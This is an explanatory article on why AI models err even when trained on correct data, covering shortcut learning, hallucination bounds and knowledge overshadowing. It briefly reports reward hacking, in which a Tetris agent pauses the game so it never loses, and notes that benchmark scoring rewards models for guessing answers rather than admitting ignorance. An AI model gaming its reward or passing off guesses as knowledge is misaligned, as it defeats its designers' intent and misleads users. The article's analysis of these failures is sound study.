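# AI failures that persist when the training data is correct, and what they mean for alignment

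## What correct training data settles and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and many of its errors come from bad ones, such as a mislabelled picture or a false sentence. But a model can also make systematic errors when every example is correct, and checking the examples more carefully does not remove these errors. They occur in image classifiers, game-playing agents and chatbots that make up birthdays. They matter for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because developers often try to align a model by giving it correct examples and feedback.

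*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small neural network experiment on telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training picture was labelled correctly, but the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had no trouble with new pictures that kept this layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where each shape sits. At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures correctly: shape, position, or number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). People intend the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule over the others.

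### How a model learns from data

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In the simplest setting, each example pairs an input, such as a picture, with a label, the answer the model should give. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model makes a prediction for an example, and a formula turns the gap between the prediction and the label into a single number, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the loss for that example. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter a small step that way. Training repeats these steps a very large number of times.

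Feedback can also come as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model acts or writes an answer and receives a number that is higher for better behaviour but doesn't show what the model should have done. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of language model training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Nobody has to write labels for this, since the right answer at each point is the next word. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, partly through examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. The rewards may come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from checks of whether the answer is right.

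### Four meanings of "clean"

People who call a training set clean may mean any of four things. One is that its labels are correct, so each name fits its picture, each sentence is true, and each reward went to behaviour that deserved it. Another is that it contains no unwanted content, such as abuse, private details or instructions for making weapons, all of which can be accurate. They may also mean that it is balanced, so no group of cases dominates the rest, or that it covers the cases that will matter in use.

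A training set can have some of these properties and lack others. The stars and moons have correct labels and no objectionable content, and showing equal numbers of each shape would not have helped. The set lacks coverage because it contains no star at the top left. Improving one property can also damage another. For example, a filter that removes every passage about poisons may also remove passages about antidotes.

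*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) points out that wrong labels and imbalanced data call for opposite treatments. Many methods weight training examples by their loss. An example whose loss stays high is probably either mislabelled or unusual. Correcting for wrong labels means giving it less weight, whereas correcting for imbalance means giving it more, because it may well come from a minority class. Loss alone does not distinguish the two cases, so the paper's method tunes the weights against a small separate set of examples known to be correct and unbiased.

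From here on, "clean data" means data in which every label, statement or reward is correct. Such data may still be unbalanced or incomplete, or contain misleading patterns.

Real data falls short of even this standard. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten benchmark test sets, and large collections of text inevitably contain errors and half-truths. Assuming clean data is useful because it isolates the failures that would remain after all those errors were fixed. It is also a generous assumption. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume error-free text when they analyze false statements by language models, and they expect realistic text to produce more false statements.

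### What the training loss measures

Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set. Suppose the set holds N examples, of which nₖ are of kind k: stars at the top right, say, or sentences about one person's birthday. Write πₖ = nₖ/N for the share of kind k, and ℓₖ(θ) for the average loss on that kind when the model's parameters are θ. The average over everything is then a sum in which each kind counts in proportion to its frequency:

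L(θ) = π₁ℓ₁(θ) + π₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + πₖℓₖ(θ)

If the labels are correct, each ℓ measures the distance from a right answer, but a model with a low total loss may still fail to behave as intended, in three ways.

Several rules may make the total equally low. If the shape rule and the position rule both sort every training picture correctly, each ℓ is zero under either rule, and so is L. Changing the shares makes no difference, since any weighted sum of zeros is zero. Only a new kind of example, on which the two rules disagree, gives them different losses. This is called underdetermination. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and checking that the 10 is right does not show which solution is intended.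 Testing on examples held back from the same source, the usual safeguard, does not help either, because the competing rules agree on those examples too.

When several rules fit the training data, which one the model learns depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. It also depends partly on chance, for instance in the random parameters with which training starts, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The structure of the network matters too. Geirhos and colleagues used a network in which every pixel has its own connections. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, could not have learned the position shortcut.

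Rare cases, meanwhile, may carry too little weight for the model to learn them in the training available. Each step of gradient descent adds up the pulls of all the kinds of example, and each pull is proportional to the share πₖ. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, make the effect visible in a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each kind of example has a parameter wₖ of its own, whose ideal value is zero, and a loss of ½wₖ². With step size α, the parameter's value after t steps is

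wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ · wₖ(0)

When α = 1, removing 99 percent of the initial error takes 7 steps for a kind that makes up half the data and about 4,600 for a kind that makes up a thousandth of it. Increasing the step size α helps little, because the updates for the most common kind become unstable once α exceeds 1/π₁, where π₁ is that kind's share of the data. The error on the rare kind would eventually fall as far, but training may stop long before then.

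The severity of this problem depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, is much less sensitive to the shares in this toy problem because it rescales each parameter's step so that πₖ largely cancels out. More training does not always help, either. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and found that, below a critical share, small language models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each one hundreds of times or more. They attribute this to the models' limited capacity, which goes to whatever lowers the total loss most. This is a reason to distinguish frequency, the absolute number of times a fact appears, from imbalance, which is how much more often one fact appears than a competing one.

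The remaining possibility is that the loss measures something other than truth. A base model p̂ assigns a probability p̂(x) to every possible text x, and the standard objective in pre-training, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p̂(x) over the texts in the training set. As before, this is a frequency-weighted sum with one term for each distinct text. Giving these texts more probability lowers the loss, but how the model distributes the rest has no effect, even if every training text is true. Probability placed on a false birthday therefore affects the loss exactly as much as probability placed on a true one that the training text omits. Conversely, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, yet it fails at the task of matching the distribution of the text. A perfect match to error-free text would also be free of errors,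 but it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

The same problem can arise in classifiers, such as the skin-cancer classifier D'Amour and colleagues cite, which relied on the surgical ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show. If so, the most accurate rule on the training pictures has to use the ink. The intended rule then has a higher loss than the shortcut, because the designers wanted a diagnosis from the skin but the loss measures accuracy on pictures that doctors had already marked. In the stars and moons example, the intended rule did just as well as the shortcut.

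### Would correcting a label remove the failure?

Suppose someone corrects every wrong label, statement and reward in a training set, changes nothing else, and trains the model again. Any failures that disappear were caused by the wrong data, and correct data was not enough to prevent those that remain.

When a model calls moons stars because similar moons were mislabelled in its training data, correcting the labels removes the failure, so this is an ordinary data error, even if the wrong labels are hard to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a set of 400,000 document images, found frequent errors that all ran in the same direction because nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began. A model trained on those labels learned the mistaken convention and applied it with high confidence. Software that flags disagreements between labels and a trained model's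 predictions was therefore of little use, and people had to review the labels to establish the error rate.

Correcting the reward also fixes failures in which a model exploits a flaw in it. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. This is called reward hacking. The algorithm was rewarded for something the designers did not want, and withholding reward during pauses would have made the trick useless. Goal misgeneralization is similar in that a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, but that goal earned full reward in training and every reward was right, so there is nothing to correct. The distinction depends on the rewards the model actually received, not on what the formula would have given in situations that never came up. One system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent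 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and then correcting the rewards removes only part of the failure.

The stars and moons example has no wrong labels to correct, and retraining would give the same result. Language models provide less artificial examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers published all its training data. That data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each with a reply that correctly rejects the premise. A fact-checker would have approved these replies, but the trained model overextended them and wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

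### Changing the data and changing the training

Murray and colleagues could reduce these false denials by leaving out examples like the one about Watt or by adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. Both changes are data curation, which covers choosing, correcting, filtering, reweighting or adding training examples. Label cleaning is the part of data curation that only finds and corrects wrong labels, statements or rewards, so it would make neither change. A failure that persists after label cleaning may therefore still be fixable by other changes to the data.

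Developers can also leave the examples alone and change the loss, the optimizer, the structure of the network or the length of training. These belong to learning dynamics, which is how the objective, the optimizer and the model's structure turn data into behaviour during training. Researchers disagree about how much effort should go to data and how much to learning dynamics, and the two overlap. The data mix, meaning which kinds of examples a training set contains and in what proportions, enters every step of gradient descent through the shares πₖ. Adding a second copy of each rare example to the training set therefore changes the relative pulls in the average gradient in the same way as doubling the weight of those examples in the loss, even though the first looks like a change to the data and the second like a change to the objective.

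*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) derives the effect of loss weights in a simplified network. These weights control how fast the network learns the features of common and rare classes, and only the relative size of these weights affects which features it learns sooner. So when two rules both fit all the data, changing the loss weights cannot make either rule fit worse, but it may change which one gradient descent reaches first.

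## Why error-free text still produces false statements about rare facts

A language model trained only on true sentences would still state falsehoods, and for some kinds of fact we can calculate a minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, each time telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season. A model can produce a plausible false statement like this, called a hallucination, even if no one has ever published a wrong birthday.

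### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair. What somebody had for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary because nothing else in the text determines it. A person's birthday is also arbitrary. If the training text omits it, all 365 dates fit the text equally well.

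How often this problem arises depends on how many such facts the training text leaves out. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, can estimate this from the training text itself. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. For facts in a training set, Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

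A corpus might contain ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the last three come from the obituaries of three different people. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear only once divided by the number of sentences, which is 3/10, or 30 percent. By this estimate, an eleventh sentence from the same source has about a 30 percent chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks.

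We can see why by removing each sentence in turn and looking for its fact in the other nine. Einstein's birthday still appears after any one removal, but removing the sentence from an obituary removes the only mention of that birthday. So in three cases out of ten, the removed sentence would have been new to someone who had read only the other nine. In general, a fact with probability p appears exactly once in N sentences with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N and summing over all facts gives the expected singleton rate, the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected probability that the next fact is unseen is the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is almost the same when the facts are rare. Ten sentences give only a very rough estimate, but the error shrinks approximately as 1/√N.

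The singletons matter because their number indicates how many similar people do not appear in the corpus at all. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, and it may memorise all three obituaries perfectly.

Kalai and Vempala expect singletons, facts that appear only once, to survive even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers remove duplicate documents and plenty of meeting notes and minor posts contain details that nobody repeats. In many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows. References to published articles, however, tend to appear repeatedly because authors, universities and indexes all list them. The singleton argument therefore covers only some hallucinations. It doesn't explain why models have notoriously invented references, for which Kalai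 and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### Calibration

A model could avoid these errors by never mentioning people whose birthdays it has not seen. Pre-training discourages this because it rewards calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. In the birthday example, about 30 percent of the source's sentences are about people missing from the corpus, so a calibrated model gives about 30 percent of its probability to statements about such people. Since it cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

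Kalai and Vempala proved a version of this for any learning algorithm. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training set, the hallucination rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. One correction is small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the training set is large. They assume a simple setting in which each document contains at most one fact and the model writes without a prompt. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

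### From writing text to judging it

The later proof compares writing text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are true texts drawn from the distribution p behind the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text x if its probability p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

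err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts the model accepts, δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability that A has in the training distribution, |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

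The proof takes only a few lines. The model misjudges a true text by rejecting it and an error by accepting it, and each type makes up half the test, so

2·err_iiv = (1 − p(A)) + |E ∩ A|/|E|

where |E ∩ A| is the number of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes accepted errors with probability at least |E ∩ A|/|E|. It writes rejected texts with probability 1 − p̂(A), which is at least 1 − p(A) − δ. Valid texts can make up no more than |V|/|E| of this, because each rejected text has probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder consists of errors. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

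Suppose the training text omits one person's birthday and the model cannot answer "I don't know". There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| = 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It classifies every wrong date correctly but misclassifies the right one, which makes err_iiv one half. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

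Suppose the model has learned every birthday in its corpus, but 20 percent of true birthday statements concern people the corpus left out. If those people come up less often than average, the model again rejects all their dates. It then misjudges 20 percent of the true half of the test, which makes err_iiv 10 percent. With perfect calibration, the bound is 20 percent minus 1/364, or about 19.7 percent, so a singleton rate of 20 percent leads to an error rate of at least about 20 percent.

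Kalai and colleagues also give a version stated directly in terms of the singleton rate, sr, for arbitrary facts. For birthdays it is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

again with at least 99 percent probability. For a million training examples, the term with N costs nearly 12 percentage points; for a billion, it costs half a point. A singleton rate of 20 percent then guarantees about 19 percent errors from a calibrated model. They also describe an algorithm that is calibrated and whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

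The inequality with err_iiv applies to more than rare facts, because a model may misjudge texts for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, even though the answer follows from a rule and requires no missing fact. The model received the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K). DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but it still cannot work out an unrecorded birthday.

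### Why pre-training favours calibration

The bound is only useful if δ is small, and the pre-training objective pushes it in that direction. Multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is one. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

−p(A)·log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and δ is the absolute value of this slope. If δ is not zero, making the model slightly more or less confident about the accepted texts would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. It also uses the average loss over the whole distribution of text, whereas training measures loss on a finite sample. A model that overfits its sample can have a very low training loss and still be badly calibrated.

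The available evidence suggests that base models are well calibrated. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. The test only measures confidence among four given options, which is easier to check than calibration over everything a model might write.

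### Models that escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything and a model that only recites sentences from an error-free corpus both escape the bound, because they are badly calibrated.

The model that always abstains gives "I don't know" far more probability than real text does, so its δ is close to one. The reciting model gives the corpus a probability of 100 percent. If 20 percent of true statements concern people missing from the corpus, only 80 percent of true text repeats facts found there, so this model's δ is 20 percent. That cancels the 20 percent from 2·err_iiv, and the bound does not guarantee an error rate above zero. A model that perfectly matched error-free text would be calibrated, so it would have to violate a different premise of the bound, that the training data does not reveal the missing facts.

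Miscalibration can also be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict text poorly. Their claim that hallucination is inevitable therefore applies only to base models.

### Would enough data solve the problem?

Earlier work used computability theory to prove that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, whatever its training data. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this result but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. They prove that the probability of hallucination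 can come as close to zero as desired, given enough good data, a suitable training algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the same distribution against which they measure calibration, and the errors arise because the sample is finite. Setting their result aside as a case in which the training data and the real world follow different distributions therefore misdescribes it. Their result is compatible with errors becoming rarer as the sample grows. A fact with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given sentence has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a million sentences, but only about a 0.005 percent chance of being absent from ten million. If the world's facts stayed fixed and the amount of text kept growing, the singleton rate would eventually approach zero. For obscure birthdays, though, the extra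 text may not exist.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies text generation from unlimited correct examples. In its model, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, and an adversary chooses one language from a known collection. The adversary reveals the language's strings one by one, and after each one the algorithm must produce a string that belongs to the language but has not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that, for any collection that can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues consider larger collections and measure the long-run fraction of steps on which the algorithm errs.

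One of their collections of languages uses a tree that branches in two at every point, with more strings attached to deeper points. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the adversary reveals a string from some point, the algorithm can safely use the others there. When those run out, the algorithm has to guess, and the adversary can then take whichever branch makes the guess wrong. The errors never stop, but they become so rare that their long-run rate is zero. For any chosen error rate above zero, a more elaborate tree gives a collection on which that rate is the lowest achievable.

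So even endless correct examples may not eliminate errors when the next choice follows no rule. But these theorems describe worst cases, in which the algorithm must answer at every step and the adversary reacts to its guesses. The world doesn't react this way. The theorems don't estimate how often an actual language model will be wrong.

### A test with private training

Training that protects privacy offers a more practical test of whether frequency matters. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model, typically by capping the example's influence on each update and adding random noise. The privacy budget, ε, sets this limit. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and an infinite ε means none. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examines how this kind of training affects factual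 accuracy.

In their most controlled experiment, the researchers taught GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, and training lasted 15 passes. Without privacy protection, a pre-trained model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. With differential privacy at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to recall it. At ε = 13 or less, which gives stronger protection, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

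Besides leaving out facts they had failed to learn, the models made claims their sources did not support. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that were new to it and then had it write articles on the same topics. An automated checker compared each claim with the original. For articles about AI, it found support for 37.7 percent of claims without privacy protection, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. These differences are modest, and the drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance. The checker's judgments agreed only weakly to moderately with human judgments of whether the source supported a claim, but the human ratings showed the same overall pattern.

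The gap was wider between models pre-trained with and without privacy protection. In VaultGemma, Google's privacy-protected model, 43.2 percent of claims about AI topics were supported, against 51.9 percent in the comparable Gemma 3.

The singleton argument concerns facts absent from the training text, while here the facts were present but the noise kept the model from learning them. The result was similar, since the models spread their probability over a wider range of next words and often wrote something false. Privacy noise changes more than the effective frequency of facts, so the best evidence on the effect of frequency is the GPT-2 experiment, which varied it directly. A separate problem is that even when a fact appears often enough to learn, the model may give a more common competing fact instead.

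The private models also show that miscalibration does not automatically reduce errors. In a toy model of who ate what and where, Ramesh and colleagues repeated some true training sentences ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. This reduced hallucinations modestly, though not steadily, while adding privacy noise to the same model increased them. Miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate in both cases, but the actual rate falls only if probability moves towards true statements or abstaining.

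### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Finished models still guess, even though post-training can teach a model to abstain. To abstain when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, a model needs only some indication that the information is missing, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the internal activity of language models helps predict whether their answers are correct.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are marked. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, giving it earns q points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore, on average, an otherwise identical model that abstains. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they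 examined used this kind of marking. Access to a search engine reduces the number of unknown facts, but guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing a birthday no longer makes sense.

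This part of their case rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks. They did not measure the effect by training the same model under both marking schemes. If they are right, the guessing that survives post-training is partly due to a flaw in the reward. The scheme marks right and wrong answers correctly, but it gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an invented date. Changing the reward could fix that flaw without supplying the missing facts.

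### How often finished models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same complaint about marking when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. The test's main score penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A rate of 50 percent means that the model guessed on half the questions it could not get right, however many there were.

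Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates for several leading models on an updated set of questions.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The bound on base models cannot explain this spread, because all of these models have gaps in what they know, yet some decline to answer where others guess. Guessing can also fall without those gaps shrinking. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy.

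A low rate of wrong guesses does not show that a model knows much. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier questions, at 1 percent. On the updated questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but it guessed more often on the rest. Together, these figures imply that Carbon answered nearly 5 percent of all the questions incorrectly, compared with about 2 percent for Argon.

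Scoring methods have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an overall ranking in October in which accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of a model's score and avoiding hallucination counts for 5 percent. Developers who want a high rank now have some reason to train their models to abstain.

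## How common facts displace less common ones

A model may get an obscure birthday wrong because the date hardly appears in its training text. But it can also get a fact wrong that appears thousands of times, if a competing fact appears far more often. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo, a language model whose training data is public, to name some outstanding male nurses. The model's list included a woman. Male nurses appear 5,124 times in the training data, and female nurses appear 112,177 times.

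A request for outstanding female AI scientists also produced men, but the data contained no mentions of female AI scientists, so low frequency alone could explain that error, without competition from more common facts. The nurse example suggests that imbalance matters too. But one prompt is weak evidence, and a passage that mentions male nurses may not name any.

The researchers call the effect knowledge overshadowing. A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), illustrates it with a model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Many training sentences connect North Korea with its leader, and few connect it with singers. The model answers as if the word "singer" were not there. The answer can be false even when every training sentence is true, because it joins the beginning of one fact to the end of another.

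### Measuring the effect

To measure this, the researchers wrote competing statements that share most of their words. Call the shared words X, the distinguishing words xₐ and x_b, and the answers Yₐ (common) and Y_b (rare). They define three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P = m/n, where m statements have the common answer and n have the rare one.
- Relative length, L, which is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In the North Korean example, six shared words and one distinguishing word give L = 7.
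- The relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR. RR is how often the model answers Yₐ when the prompt contains xₐ, so that Yₐ is right. HR is how often it answers Yₐ when the prompt contains x_b, so that Yₐ is wrong.

If a model gives the common answer, Yₐ, 90 percent of the time when that answer is right and 45 percent of the time when it is wrong, R is 45/90, or 50 percent. Dividing by the first rate, RR, adjusts for models that have not learned the common answer well enough to overuse it. Other wrong answers do not count towards R.

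Zhang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, which are correct by construction and could not have appeared in any earlier training data. At P = 100, a hundred statements share a template and an answer, each with its own distinguishing tokens. One more statement has the same template but a different answer. This rare statement appears once per pass through the data whether P is 2 or 100, so raising P increases the imbalance without changing how often the rare statement appears in each pass.

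The ratios ran from 2:1 to 100:1. R lay between roughly 20 and 60 percent in the published plots, and it rose with the logarithm of P:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Here α is the slope and P_c is the ratio at which the line reaches zero, both fitted to the data. Under this formula, every doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to R. The effects of L and of model size follow formulas of the same form.

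When a longer prompt shares more context with a familiar problem, the model can more easily ignore the word that makes the prompt different. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box may be alive or dead until someone looks. The researchers asked GPT-4o how likely the cat was to be alive if it was already dead when placed in the box. The model answered 0 percent when the prompt was short, but 50 percent when the prompt described the contents of the box at greater length, although the cat was still dead.

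The researchers tested the formulas on ordinary English by fine-tuning existing models on invented facts. One set placed five events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, so a model that overgeneralised would put the sixth in Dubai too. Formulas fitted to the random tokens predicted the fine-tuned models' rates of overgeneralisation with an average relative error of 8 percent. If the actual rate were 50 percent, an error of that size would mean a prediction of about 46 or 54 percent.

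The individual rates in the 2024 paper follow a straight line less closely. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on event locations, R was 28.8 percent at 10:1, 40.2 at 25:1, 52.4 at 50:1 and 76.0 at 100:1. Doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added about 12 points, and doubling it again added about 24. On random tokens, R for Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, rose from 78.5 percent at 10:1 to 100 percent at 100:1, well above the rates in the 2025 plots. Both papers support the direction of the effect, but a developer could not rely on a value of α from one experiment in another.

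### Why training tolerates the mistake

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation. They derive an upper bound on the model's error on the common statements, which tightens as P and L grow. But the bound does not directly cover the rare statements, so it does not prove that the model does worse on them. The training loss explains overshadowing more directly.

Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word. The best it can do is to predict each answer with its overall frequency, which means giving the common answer a probability of P/(P + 1) and the rare one 1/(P + 1). Its average loss on the answer is then

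[P/(P + 1)] · ln((P + 1)/P) + [1/(P + 1)] · ln(P + 1)

The loss is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A model that used the word perfectly would have a loss of zero, so this average is also the most that learning to use the word can reduce the loss per example.

| | P = 2 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each common case | 0.405 | 0.010 |
| Loss on each rare case | 1.099 | 4.615 |
| Average loss | 0.637 | 0.056 |
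| Rare cases' share of the total loss | 58% | 82% |

The loss on each rare case is about four times as high at 100:1 as at 2:1, but rare cases are so few that the average gain from learning the word is about eleven times smaller. In ordinary text, a model has many other things to learn, so it may pick up a gain of 0.056 nats per example late or not at all. Checking calibration does not reveal the mistake either, because the model's probabilities match the overall frequencies of the two answers.

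The average explains only part of the effect, because in these experiments the rare statement appears equally often at every ratio. At each appearance, gradient descent raises the rare answer's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives that answer. This quantity is 0.67 at 2:1 and 0.99 at 100:1, so each push is only about one and a half times as strong, while the odds against the rare answer are 50 times as high and the number of pushes is the same.

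In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Pythia family, which share a design but differ in size, on the same kind of random-token statements and measured R after each pass. R often rose to nearly 100 percent early on and later fell to zero. At first, the rare statements contributed little of the total loss because the model had not learned the common ones either. As the model learned the common statements, the rare ones made up more of the remaining loss, and R began to fall. The table shows why this can happen. At 100:1, once a model predicts from overall frequencies, the rare statements are about 1 percent of the examples but account for 82 percent of the remaining loss.

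In this small setting, further training ended the displacement. Models trained on larger datasets, which contained more rare facts, needed more passes over the data to recover them. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on trillions of tokens never train on the rare facts enough to recover them fully. That is plausible, but their datasets had at most 26 million tokens.

### Whether larger models displace more

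Zhang and colleagues also found higher rates in larger models, and concluded that scale makes overshadowing worse. In the 2025 plots, with P and L both fixed at 5, the rate R rises from roughly 20 percent in the smallest model to 40 percent in the largest. If this held generally, larger, more capable models would get more of the less common facts wrong, even when all their training data was correct.

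The evidence comes from very little text compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pre-training. The body of the 2025 paper reports 19.6 million tokens of synthetic training data, but one of its tables lists 1.96 million. The appendix lists 11,800 synthetic statements, which would average about 1,660 tokens each under the larger total and about 166 under the smaller. The smaller total is more plausible because the prompts were at most 100 times as long as their distinguishing words.

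The 2024 paper reports R for each model on random tokens, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
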